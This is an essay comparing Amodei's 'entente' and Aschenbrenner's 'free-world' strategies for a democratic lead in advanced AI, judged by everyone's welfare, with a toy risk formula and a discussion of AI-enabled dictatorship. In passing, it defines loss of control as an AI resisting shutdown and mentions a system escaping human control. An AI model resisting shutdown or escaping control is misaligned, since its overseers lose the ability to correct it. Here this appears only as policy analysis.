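# Strategies for a democratic lead in advanced AI, judged by the welfare of everyone

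## The two strategies and how they have developed since 2024

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2024, a growing number of writers, officials and companies have argued that AI will soon be powerful enough to settle wars and keep governments in office, so democracies should build the most capable systems first and stay ahead of authoritarian states, above all China. The best-known versions of this argument are two essays from 2024, one published in June by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, and the other in October by Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic. Both men say that a democratic lead would also benefit people outside the leading countries, so it is fair to judge their strategies by the expected effect on everyone's wellbeing, with no extra weight for compatriots.

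Companies train today's AI models by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips, and "compute" means the processing power this takes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all such work. Export controls are government rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. The ones relevant here cover the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct them, for instance because a system can resist a shutdown.

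### Amodei's entente strategy

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is about what could go right with AI, such as cures for most diseases, relief from mental illness, and fast growth in poor countries. The strategy takes up a few paragraphs in the section on peace and governance, and Amodei calls it his "current guess" at the best approach. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI and sets the bar somewhat below superintelligence. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do from a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate tasks or together on one. Amodei thought this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

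Amodei expects AI to improve health more or less by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy and peace. AI can help either side in a conflict, and it is likely to greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore thinks democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them and partly, going beyond self-defence, so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

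His plan runs roughly as follows:

1. A coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for powerful AI.
2. It scales up quickly, so that its models improve faster than anyone else's.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to key resources such as chips and chipmaking equipment. Together with the first two steps, this should produce a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one.
4. It uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Amodei calls this the stick.
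5. It offers the benefits of powerful AI to a wider and wider group of countries, which in exchange support its strategy to promote democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei likens it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
6. As support grows, the coalition isolates its worst adversaries, until they do better by taking the same bargain. They give up competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits, and avoid a fight with a stronger enemy.

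If this works, the result could be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved that year, when the political scientist Francis Fukuyama was writing about the final triumph of liberal democracy. Amodei hopes that this time the triumph will last, because the democracies may be able to turn a temporary lead in AI into a durable one. He says this will be very difficult and will require close cooperation between private AI companies and governments, as well as unusual wisdom in balancing carrot and stick. He does not say what the coalition should do if an adversary refuses the bargain.

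The other half of the plan concerns politics within countries. Amodei thinks that once democracies control the best AI, they can win the information war by countering autocracies' propaganda and opening channels of information that those governments lack the technical ability to block. He imagines every dissident carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, the activist who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. The coalition would probably not need propaganda of its own. Better health and education would also help democracy, since he expects people whose other needs are met to want more say in how they live.

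"Entente" is French for an understanding, and historians use it for the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War. Amodei took the phrase "entente strategy" from RAND, an American research organisation that has long worked on defence. In a footnote, he says it is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes the idea, also traces the word to Amodei and RAND, and adds in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that other supporters privately say "hegemony" or "crush China". No RAND paper under that title seems to have appeared by October 2026. RAND did publish a broader study by Mazarr and Agachi (2025), *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, which sets out six archetypal strategies and some first steps that would make sense under any of them. Amodei's few paragraphs therefore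 remain the main public statement of the entente strategy under that name.

### Aschenbrenner's free-world strategy

Aschenbrenner wrote at far greater length and in more military terms. At OpenAI he had worked on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems smarter than their makers, and he released his essay on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024). *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that OpenAI had fired him that April. He says he was fired for seeking outside comments on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, so he also had a business that depended on his forecast.

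In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argues that hundreds of millions of copies of such a system could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. He calls this the intelligence explosion and expects superintelligence by about 2030.

Aschenbrenner argues that whoever has superintelligence first would hold a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower any rival. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition barely matched the size of Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, but had weapons some 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war took a hundred hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligent systems can do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of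 one to three years in AI becomes a similar gap in weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. In a very fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

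He did not think the United States was certain to win the race. China's best chips were behind, but he judged them good enough for a determined state willing to pay more, and in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He thought China could make up for its weaker algorithms by stealing American ones. Security at American laboratories was so poor, in his view, that Chinese spies could take the key research secrets or even a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which amount to a copy of the system.

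Safety is the other reason for wanting a lead. Aschenbrenner regards the control of superhuman AI as an unsolved but solvable problem, and he expects times when the leader should slow down. It might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or to move a large part of its compute from making systems more capable to making them safe. It could do this and stay in front with what he calls a healthy lead, "say 2 years", but not with a lead of two months.

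The chapter "The Project" describes who would do all this. Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he insists that this is first of all a prediction. He thinks the likely form is a joint venture between the government, the big cloud-computing companies and the AI laboratories, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than outright nationalisation. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

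He also thinks it the only sane option, and gives several reasons:

- A private chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and centuries-old institutions restrain a state better than a company's board restrains its boss.
- Only the state can protect the weights against the full effort of Chinese intelligence.
- During the intelligence explosion someone will have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data within days, and ordinary regulation moves too slowly for that.
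- Rival laboratories would each be tempted to race on, whereas a merged project could decide to spend its lead on safety.

He grants that the government may do the job badly. He says Congress should oversee the work and suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials. Once the most dangerous period is over, companies would go back to developing civilian uses privately, much as Boeing built the 707 airliner on what it had learned from bombers.

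Aschenbrenner proposes involving other countries at two levels. The first is a close alliance to build superintelligence, modeled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt on the atomic bomb. It would include Japan, South Korea, Britain and the other members of NATO. The second is an offer to all other countries, including non-democracies. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against the countries that accept. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments, and accept limits on technology with military uses.

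Washington offers Beijing a deal only when it is clear that the United States will win. China receives a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return accepts common safety rules and a ban on the spread of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier treaty would collapse because either side could gain so much by secretly racing ahead, whereas a Chinese government that knows it has lost has no better option than to sign. The offer should also come early enough to keep Beijing from a last, desperate attack on the Western effort.

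### Where the two differ

Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want allies and government involvement, but their plans differ in who would be in command. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that works closely with private AI companies, and his plan doesn't require those companies to merge or answer to a single government. Aschenbrenner wants the US government to lead a national project that allies would join, though he hopes their presence will act as a check on how America uses its power.

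The two strategies differ more sharply in their terms for everyone else. Amodei offers benefits to countries that support a strategy to promote democracy, and he hopes that AI will weaken autocracies from within. Aschenbrenner would ask other governments to stay out of developing superintelligence, but would leave their political systems alone. The difference is greatest for people in China. The entente strategy aims, at least over time, to change how they are governed, while the free-world strategy, if its last step goes to plan, includes a promise of noninterference to their current rulers.

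The two strategies also differ on the purpose of the lead. Aschenbrenner sees much of its value in the chance to slow down. Amodei's 2024 passage doesn't mention slowing down, perhaps because he wrote the essay to describe AI's benefits and mostly set its risks aside. He gives no figure for the lead's length, and he wants it to become durable, which goes beyond a two-year margin for getting through a dangerous period.

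### From the carrot to the chip

Events soon tested the third step of Amodei's plan. Around the turn of 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that in some respects came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost about 17 per cent of its stock market value, and it seemed reasonable to ask whether export controls were worth having. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei answered that they mattered more than before.

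Amodei estimates that the cost of training a model of given quality falls about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the leading American models, which accounts for perhaps another factor of two in training cost. A model like V3 could therefore have cost about eight times less than the American models of a year earlier and still been on trend, and he thinks DeepSeek saved no more than that. Such savings do not reduce the demand for chips, because companies immediately spend them on smarter models. AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he expected it in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, and had probably bought some of them legally. Smugglers can hide a trade of that size, but he doubts that they could hide one of $10 billion, let alone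 $100 billion.

If China gets its millions of chips, the world will be bipolar, and Amodei fears that China would pull ahead even from parity, since it could put more of its talent, capital and industry into military uses. If it does not, the world will be unipolar, at least for a while, and the lead might last because AI helps to build better AI. He writes that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting the chips. Export controls were one element of the 2024 plan and are now central to it, while the offer to share AI's benefits appears only in a footnote. There Amodei says that everyone should be able to benefit from AI, including people in authoritarian countries, and that the aim is only to prevent those countries from gaining military dominance. He does not repeat the condition about promoting democracy.

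Anthropic turned this line of thought into a company programme on 14 May 2026. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies use this lead to set the rules, most of the world economy runs on American AI, and the United States gains leverage over China on AI governance and trade. In the second, the United States has failed to act. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state and economy adopt them faster, and cheap Chinese data centres win customers in poorer countries.

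The target is ambitious, given that Anthropic puts the present American lead at "at least several months" and calls even that uncertain. Anthropic bases its case that the target is within reach on compute, citing an analysis in which Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It says Chinese laboratories have kept up by getting around the controls. They smuggle chips, and they rent time on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is legal because the law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. They also practise distillation, which means training their own models on answers collected from a rival's model on a huge scale, in this case through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic therefore proposes closing the loopholes in chip and equipment controls, punishing and preventing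 distillation, and promoting American AI exports. It has a commercial interest in all three, because it sells AI in competition with these laboratories and says it is a victim of distillation.

The paper differs from the 2024 essay in tone and in some of its substance. Sharing the benefits now mostly means selling American products abroad. Anthropic says it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and it does not ask for political change in China. It rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest, which leaves no obvious moment for a deal like Aschenbrenner's. But it now makes a safety argument close to his, that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and that safety talks with China would go best with a large lead. Amodei's own writing has meanwhile focused more on danger, first in "The Adolescence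 of Technology", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel to the 2024 essay, and then in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026), which calls for coordination on the speed of development.

### How far Washington has moved towards a national project

Aschenbrenner's idea reached Congress within months. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China but can only make recommendations, used its annual report to urge Congress to establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what such a programme would involve, points out that a project using the existing supply chain might install Chinese means of surveillance or sabotage in its own data centres. Factories in Taiwan also do most of the making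 and packaging of AI chips, and moving this supply chain to the United States would take years.

The government's most consistent policy has been to deny chips to China. It imposed the first broad controls in 2022 and tightened them in October 2023, and according to Anthropic, three successive administrations have contributed. The controls serve both strategies, but they are not a national project.

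President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but its content is more modest. The order directs the Department of Energy to work with companies to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI platform for research. Its stated goal is faster scientific discovery, with no mention of reaching superintelligence before China. It does not merge the AI companies or put their most advanced models under government command.

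On 4 October 2026, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". The choice of an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the security agencies would step in. It is too early to tell whether the Force will build AI itself, supervise the companies that do, or mainly coordinate policy. For now, the leading American models still come from competing private firms. Aschenbrenner expected the Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, so his forecast could still prove correct.

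## What it means to judge these strategies impartially

The impartial welfare standard ranks the two strategies, and any alternative to them, by everyone's expected wellbeing, counted equally. Expected wellbeing is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The interests of two groups may diverge. Members are people living in the democracies that would hold the lead, and outsiders are everyone else, including people in China.

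### Where the standard comes from

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, gave the best-known statement of the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes him as finding it self-evident that "the good of any one individual is of no more importance" than the good of any other, from the point of view of the universe. He added that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at some part of it. One can accept the claim about importance without the claim about what to aim at, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel roughly does. He grants that everyone's good is equally important from the universe's point of view, but asks whether this should dominate our practical reasoning when each of us has our own life to live. His doubt has considerable force when someone is deciding how to spend a salary, but less when a coalition of states is deciding how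 to handle a technology that might kill everyone or put one government above all the others. The standard needs only the claim about importance, because it ranks strategies without settling how much any particular person must give up for the best one.

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) applied this way of thinking to foreigners in need. He wrote it in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. His principle is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether the person we can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He accepts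 that we may be better at judging what people nearby need, but thinks that modern transport and communications have largely removed this excuse. He applied the same principle to governments, noting that Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, while its share of the unrecoverable development costs of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, already exceeded £275 million.

Three decades later, Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, wrote that as far as he knew nobody had disputed his claim about distance as such. But defenders of national loyalty can accept that claim, because they appeal to shared citizenship rather than distance. Singer's principle also doesn't settle the choice between racing and restraint by itself. Both camps believe they are preventing something very bad, and each could say that the other's policy sacrifices something of comparable importance. Deciding between them requires estimating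 how bad and how likely the harms are.

Counting people equally also doesn't require treating them identically. In 1793 William Godwin imagined a rescuer who could save either a chambermaid or Archbishop Fénelon from a burning building, when Fénelon was about to write a book that would improve thousands of lives. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's own mother. Many readers have found this conclusion repellent, but Godwin gives no extra weight to Fénelon himself and would save him because of the other people who would benefit. Similarly, someone could favour an American lead in AI without thinking that Americans matter more than anyone else, if that lead would do enough good for the rest of the world.

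The economist John Harsanyi proposed making such judgments by choosing between social systems as if we had the same chance of ending up in any position in them, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Applied to AI, this means that groups count in proportion to their numbers. A person who did not know who she would be would have to assume that she was probably outside any plausible coalition of democracies, since most of humanity would be.

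Amartya Sen distinguishes between closed and open impartiality. Closed impartiality is fairness within a fixed group. A coalition that weighed only its own citizens' interests, however fairly, would be impartial only in this sense. Open impartiality also requires adequate attention to the viewpoints of people outside the group. Both of the 2024 essays came from the American AI industry, and people in Lagos or Chengdu may not value what an American lead would bring them in the way an American author assumes. An impartial judge therefore needs to know what outsiders think would make their lives better, and cannot simply accept an estimate from the coalition's planners.

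### National interest and national duty

Much of the case against racing, including Tegmark's, appeals to US national interest. But racing could be bad for the United States and still good for the world, or the reverse. Some of these arguments also apply when everyone's welfare counts equally. If racing makes loss of control more likely, for example, it endangers people in Kenya as much as people in Ohio. The argument that racing would waste American money or weaken American industry is much weaker by this standard, because others may gain what Americans lose.

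The standard also leaves room for special duties between citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) distinguishes strict and moderate versions of the view that all human beings belong to one moral community. Moderate cosmopolitans hold that we have duties to help people everywhere and additional duties to compatriots. Strict cosmopolitans deny that shared citizenship adds anything to the duty to help, but even they can approve of serving one's fellow citizens when that is the best available way to do good for human beings. The ancient Stoics similarly thought that nobody can serve all people equally well, and that the best service a person can give usually involves politics somewhere.

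Officials can therefore spend their careers on their own country's affairs and still meet the standard, but they cannot defend a policy just by showing that it is good for their country.

### The partialist objection

Many people will think this is still too much to ask, because governments act on behalf of particular people, who pay taxes to them and can vote them out. On this view, an American president who accepted a worse future for Americans in return for a somewhat better one for foreigners would be betraying the people she works for. Philosophers called partialists hold that some favouritism is morally admirable and that impartial principles cannot fully explain why. They point out that we would find it monstrous if parents regarded their child as merely one among millions, and that most people consider loyalty to one's country a virtue.

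*Cosmopolitanism: a critique* makes the political version of the objection. It accepts as a truism that every human being is equally an object of moral concern, but argues that it is a mistake to infer from this that we have no special duties owed only to some people. On this argument, citizens of a political community have duties to one another because they stand in relations of reciprocity and pursue projects that reflect their own culture.

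There are several ways to fill in the argument, and strict cosmopolitans have an answer to each, though not always a decisive one:

- Citizens receive benefits from each other and owe something in return. Cosmopolitans reply that the benefits come largely from the state, and that citizens can repay it by cooperating and obeying the law. It does not follow that they should give to a local charity before a foreign one.
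- Citizens all have a deep interest in a working state, so they have implicitly agreed to put each other first. Here the reply is that a working state may need only law-abiding people, some of whom serve it because they think this is the best way to help humanity. A Kantian compromise holds that just democracies do need a special commitment from their citizens, and that anyone who wants justice everywhere has reason to approve of it.
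- Citizenship is like friendship or brotherhood, which would not be what they are without special obligations. This depends on how good the comparison is, and a person can have 300 million fellow citizens without having met most of them.

### Goodin's answer

The political philosopher Robert Goodin gave a different reply in *What is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He accepts that governments have special duties to their citizens, but thinks partialists misunderstand where these duties come from.

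Goodin starts by using established principles of law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion. He finds that states must in some ways be more careful with foreigners than with their own people, which is at odds with the slogan that compatriots come first. A government may tax its citizens even when they live abroad, but it may not tax foreigners abroad on what they earn there. It may let a factory's fumes damage the health of its own citizens, but not that of people across the border. American law capped the liability of civilian nuclear operators at $560 million. Goodin writes that if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had partially melted down and contaminated Canada, international law would not have accepted that cap on damages owed to Canadians.

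So the duty to help is stronger towards compatriots, while the duty not to harm is often stronger towards foreigners. We cannot explain this by treating the state as a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits, because we don't really hold that principle. It would require states to give full membership to guest workers who have contributed for years, and to expel citizens with severe disabilities from birth who will always receive more than they contribute. Many states do neither, and most of us are glad that they don't expel disabled citizens.

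Goodin proposes instead that special duties are shares of a general duty. Suppose that hundreds of people on a beach see a swimmer drowning. They all have a duty to help, but if they all swim out at once, they will get in each other's way and several people may drown. It is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, patients do better with their own doctor than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. States also divide up a general duty. We all have duties to everyone, and borders assign each person to a government that is responsible for carrying out those duties toward them.

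If this is right, a government's duty to its citizens gets all its moral force from the general duty, and it can be overridden when the arrangement works badly. All other states are jointly responsible for people whose own state cannot or will not protect them. A state acts wrongly if it presses its own citizens' claims hard to the disadvantage of people who have no advocate. Goodin thinks the present assignment of responsibilities is very imperfect, and concludes that giving priority to compatriots is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

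A convinced partialist can object that loyalty to one's country is valuable in itself, and that Goodin reduces it to an administrative convenience. But even a partialist should hesitate before applying this view to an AI race. The conventional priority for compatriots is mainly about help, such as who should receive a government's money and protection. A race that raises the chance of global catastrophe endangers foreigners, which makes it more like the fumes crossing the border than like a small foreign-aid budget. Goodin was not writing about AI, and a small added risk is different from certain damage. Still, someone can put compatriots first in matters of aid and also think it wrong to endanger other countries for their sake.

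### An impartial case for a national lead

Both sides of the debate over AI can draw on Goodin's account. A defender of a democratic lead can point out that he judges assignments of responsibility by their results. If somebody is going to have decisive power over the world, the impartial choice is whoever would use it best for everyone, which may well be a group of democracies. The defender can also use Goodin's point about people without a protector. Amodei wants democracies to be strong enough to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies, and on Goodin's view the victims of those abuses are partly everyone's concern. Many people could accept this argument without believing that Americans or Europeans matter more than others.

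The lifeguard is an awkward model for the leader in AI, however. Someone appoints a lifeguard, whereas outsiders would have had no part in choosing the coalition. A community can also dismiss an incompetent lifeguard, and Goodin insists that responsibility must always remain open to reassignment. If the democracies make their lead durable, as Amodei hopes they can, it is hard to see who could take the job away from them for doing it badly. And states assign responsibility for helping their own people, which is very different from permission to dominate other people for those people's own good. Goodin treats nonintervention as the traditional master norm of international law.

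Judging these strategies impartially requires saying what each would probably lead to and how good that would be for the people who have to live with it. Impartiality alone doesn't favor either side.

### A way to compare the strategies

A simple formula makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose that a strategy leads to catastrophe with probability r, and give catastrophe a value of 0. If the world avoids catastrophe, either democracies or an authoritarian state will hold the lead. Let q be the chance that it is the democracies. D is the value of a democratic lead to the average person in some group, and A is the value of an authoritarian lead to the same person. The strategy is then worth

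(1 − r) × [A + q × (D − A)]

The part in square brackets is what a person can expect if there is no catastrophe. Assuming D is larger than A, she receives at least A and, with probability q, the difference between them as well. The factor in front reduces this to account for the chance that nobody receives anything.

The following figures are invented and are not forecasts. If the world avoids catastrophe, racing gives democracies a 90 per cent chance of leading and restraint gives them 60 per cent. Restraint carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures for restraint already include the possibility that it fails. Members are 15 per cent of humanity. A democratic lead is worth 100 to each of them and an authoritarian lead only 10. Outsiders have less at stake in who leads, because someone else will lead either way. A democratic lead is worth 70 to each of them and an authoritarian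 lead 50.

For members, restraint is worth 0.9 × (10 + 0.6 × 90), or 57.6. Racing would be worth 91 without risk, and (1 − r) × 91 with a chance r of catastrophe, so it is better for members until r reaches about 37 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for outsiders and for everyone, counting each person equally.

| Whose welfare counts | D | A | Value of restraint | Value of racing without catastrophe | Racing is better until r reaches about |
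|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 10 | 57.6 | 91.0 | 37% |
| Outsiders | 70 | 50 | 55.8 | 68.0 | 18% |
| Everyone | 74.5 | 44 | 56.1 | 71.5 | 22% |
| Everyone, if A is 10 for outsiders too | 74.5 | 10 | 43.8 | 68.1 | 36% |

Race risk is the extra probability of catastrophe, through loss of control or war, from competing for the lead. In this example, restraint already carries a 10 per cent risk, so members should accept up to about 27 percentage points of race risk, outsiders about 8, and an impartial judge about 12. If racing raised the total risk to 30 per cent, members would want to race, outsiders would want to stop them, and the impartial judge would side with the outsiders.

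The last row assumes that an authoritarian lead would be as bad for outsiders as for members, and changes nothing else. The impartial limit then rises to about 36 per cent, almost the same as the members' own. Two people can therefore count everyone equally, agree about all the probabilities, and still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how outsiders would fare under each leader. The probabilities also matter. With the original values, if restraint left democracies with an 80 per cent chance of leading rather than 60, the impartial limit would fall to about 14 per cent.

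The example also shows how much the disagreement with partialists affects the result. If the coalition counts each of its own members five times, the limit rises from 22 to 28 per cent, a smaller change than the one from altering the outsiders' value of A.

### What the formula leaves out

A total does not show how gains and losses are distributed. In the original example, racing at a 20 per cent risk is slightly better than restraint for the world as a whole. Each member gains about 15 points from it and each outsider loses about 1.4, although the outsiders have no say. John Rawls objected that reasoning of this kind does not take seriously the distinction between persons. John Taurek went further and denied that different people's goods add up to an overall good. Even someone who rejects Taurek's view can think that people have a right not to face a risk of death that others chose for them.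 Someone who believes this may reject racing at risks well below the impartial limit, and the formula does not account for such a right.

Some outcomes may also be worse than extinction. A regime that used AI to torture people or keep them in permanent terror might deserve a negative value. In the example, the limit is at most 40 per cent if A is zero or above, but it rises to about 49 per cent if A averages −20 across humanity. A negative A also implies that extinction would be better than an authoritarian lead. This is a drastic claim about billions of lives, and anyone who relies on it should say so openly. Many catastrophes, however, would leave survivors. A war might kill hundreds of millions of people in some countries and few in others, so giving everyone a value of 0 would be too crude.

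Considering only two possible leaders is another simplification. Power could end up with a company, or with a small group that takes over a democracy from within. It could also remain divided among several states, as it perhaps would under a successful agreement, and outsiders might prefer this to any single leader. The formula as used here also assumes that D is the same however the democracies came to lead. A government that won after years of secrecy and emergency powers might treat outsiders, and its own citizens, worse than one that led without a race.

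Future generations are harder to account for. Extinction would prevent them from ever living, but if humanity survives they would live under whichever order emerges, so counting them does not necessarily favour caution. If they all face the same D and A as people today, both figures grow by the same factor and the limits in the table stay the same. The limits change if the gap between D and A changes over time. If dictatorships built on AI fall after a few decades, as others have, most people in a long future would live much the same lives whoever led at first, and the limit drops towards the 10 per cent at which racing adds no risk. If AI instead removes the usual ways in which rulers lose power, the gap could last as long as humanity does. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is a loss, and to whom, if people who might have lived never come to exist.

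## How much worse an authoritarian lead would be, and for whom

Much of the case for both strategies rests on the fear that a dictatorship with powerful AI might never end. Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner sets this argument out formally, and neither puts it in terms of everyone's welfare, but their writings support an impartial version that goes roughly like this:

1. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders. Powerful AI removes that need.
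2. A ruler who doesn't need people's cooperation can stay in power permanently.
3. China's party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it controls, would use AI in this way at home. If it had the lead, it would spread the same kind of rule abroad.
4. A democratic lead would prevent this.

If all four claims are true, a democratic lead would save billions of people, including many not yet born, from much worse lives. Someone who gives Americans no extra weight could then accept considerable risks to secure that lead. But outsiders' positions differ greatly from one another, so the argument depends on a different claim for each group.

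| Group | What they have to fear | What a democratic lead would have to do for them |
|---|---|---|
| People in China | Permanent repression by their own government | Keep powerful AI from that government, or help to change it |
| People in countries China might dominate | Conquest or coercion, perhaps followed by similar rule | Deter China or defeat it |
| People elsewhere | Imported surveillance technology and dependence on a distant power | Treat them better than China would |

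### Rule without enforcers

Today's autocracies rely on people to carry out their orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that this limits how repressive they can be, because people are often unwilling to follow very inhumane orders. Nicolae Ceaușescu's 24-year rule in Romania, for example, collapsed when the army changed sides in December 1989. Amodei worries about four tools that could replace soldiers and informers. Armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. An AI agent that has known someone for years could shape all of their opinions. An AI adviser, or "virtual Bismarck", could tell the ruler how to combine the other three. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner adds robotic police and near-perfect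 lie detection, all controlled by a single leader.

Academic work supports a weaker claim. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) similarly holds that surveillance makes repression, censorship and co-optation (winning over possible opponents) more precise and cost-effective. A government that needs fewer informers still needs people to make arrests, and they can still refuse. Repression without people would require machines that no government yet has. The ruler would also have to be sure of controlling them, since an AI system that escapes human control would not obey a dictator any more than it would anyone else.

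### Would it last?

Lock-in means a political order becomes permanent because AI removes the usual ways rulers lose power. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could eliminate basically all historical threats to a dictator, since a perfectly obedient robot army would not join a coup or a popular rebellion.

That leaves defeat by a foreign power and a change of mind in the leadership. A regime with a decisive advantage would have no reason to fear defeat, and Amodei argues that even a balance of power might not help. The world could split into blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each strong enough to resist the others and each repressing a population without powerful AI of its own. A change of mind is harder to rule out. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms came from inside the Soviet leadership, and every dictator eventually dies and leaves the system to somebody else. To prevent such changes,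 a ruler would have to want to bind his successors and trust machines to do it. An AI-enabled dictatorship could therefore be very hard to overthrow and still not be permanent. Nobody knows how likely a permanent dictatorship is, but even a modest chance matters a great deal if it would affect every later generation.

Aschenbrenner gives a reason to fear lock-in that doesn't assume the Chinese government's values are worse than American ones. He says he believes in freedom and democracy "because I don't know what the right values are". Confident people have often turned out to be wrong, so he would rather trust error correction, experimentation, competition and adaptation than any particular plan for humanity. A person in Chengdu who disagrees with most Americans about how to live could accept this reason, as long as she thinks she or her children might learn something about that question.

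But the argument counts just as much against a permanent order run by democracies. If error correction is what matters, a temporary democratic lead is better than a durable one. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", and Aschenbrenner wants every country outside the leading alliance to give up building superintelligence. Both would weaken competition between political systems, and Aschenbrenner says he trusts that competition more than his own values. He seems aware of the problem, since he writes that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist crushing dissent.

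### China's record at home

Anthropic uses Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, as its main example of what a Chinese lead would mean. It says state security agencies there have systematically used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, and that humans alone could not have carried out repression on this scale. It also says the Communist Party uses AI to censor speech and to hack companies and governments. Aschenbrenner's list goes well beyond AI. He says the government put a million Uyghurs in concentration camps, crushed a free Hong Kong, passes all text messages through a censor, and summons families to police stations when a child overseas attends a protest.

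Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and Aschenbrenner runs a fund that bets on AGI, so work by researchers with no such stake is a useful check on their claims. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* describes China as an advanced form of "informational autocracy", a government that relies heavily on controlling what people know. According to the paper, its particular strength is combining sophisticated surveillance and censorship with targeted repression. This description fits Anthropic's account quite well.

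It is less clear how much of the repression depends on AI. Aschenbrenner's list includes many citizens who report on their neighbours, which suggests that the Chinese government still needs a lot of people to carry it out. Xinjiang is therefore good evidence that the party-state will use whatever AI it has against its own citizens, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace the people who enforce the repression.

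A government also doesn't need to lead the world in AI to use it for repression at home. China built its system in Xinjiang while American companies were ahead. And surveillance may help a government catch up. The 2021 paper describes a feedback loop in which surveillance produces data, the data improve AI, and better AI improves surveillance. But it warns that censorship and repression can damage an economy's ability to innovate, which would make the lead harder to win.

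### From repression at home to domination abroad

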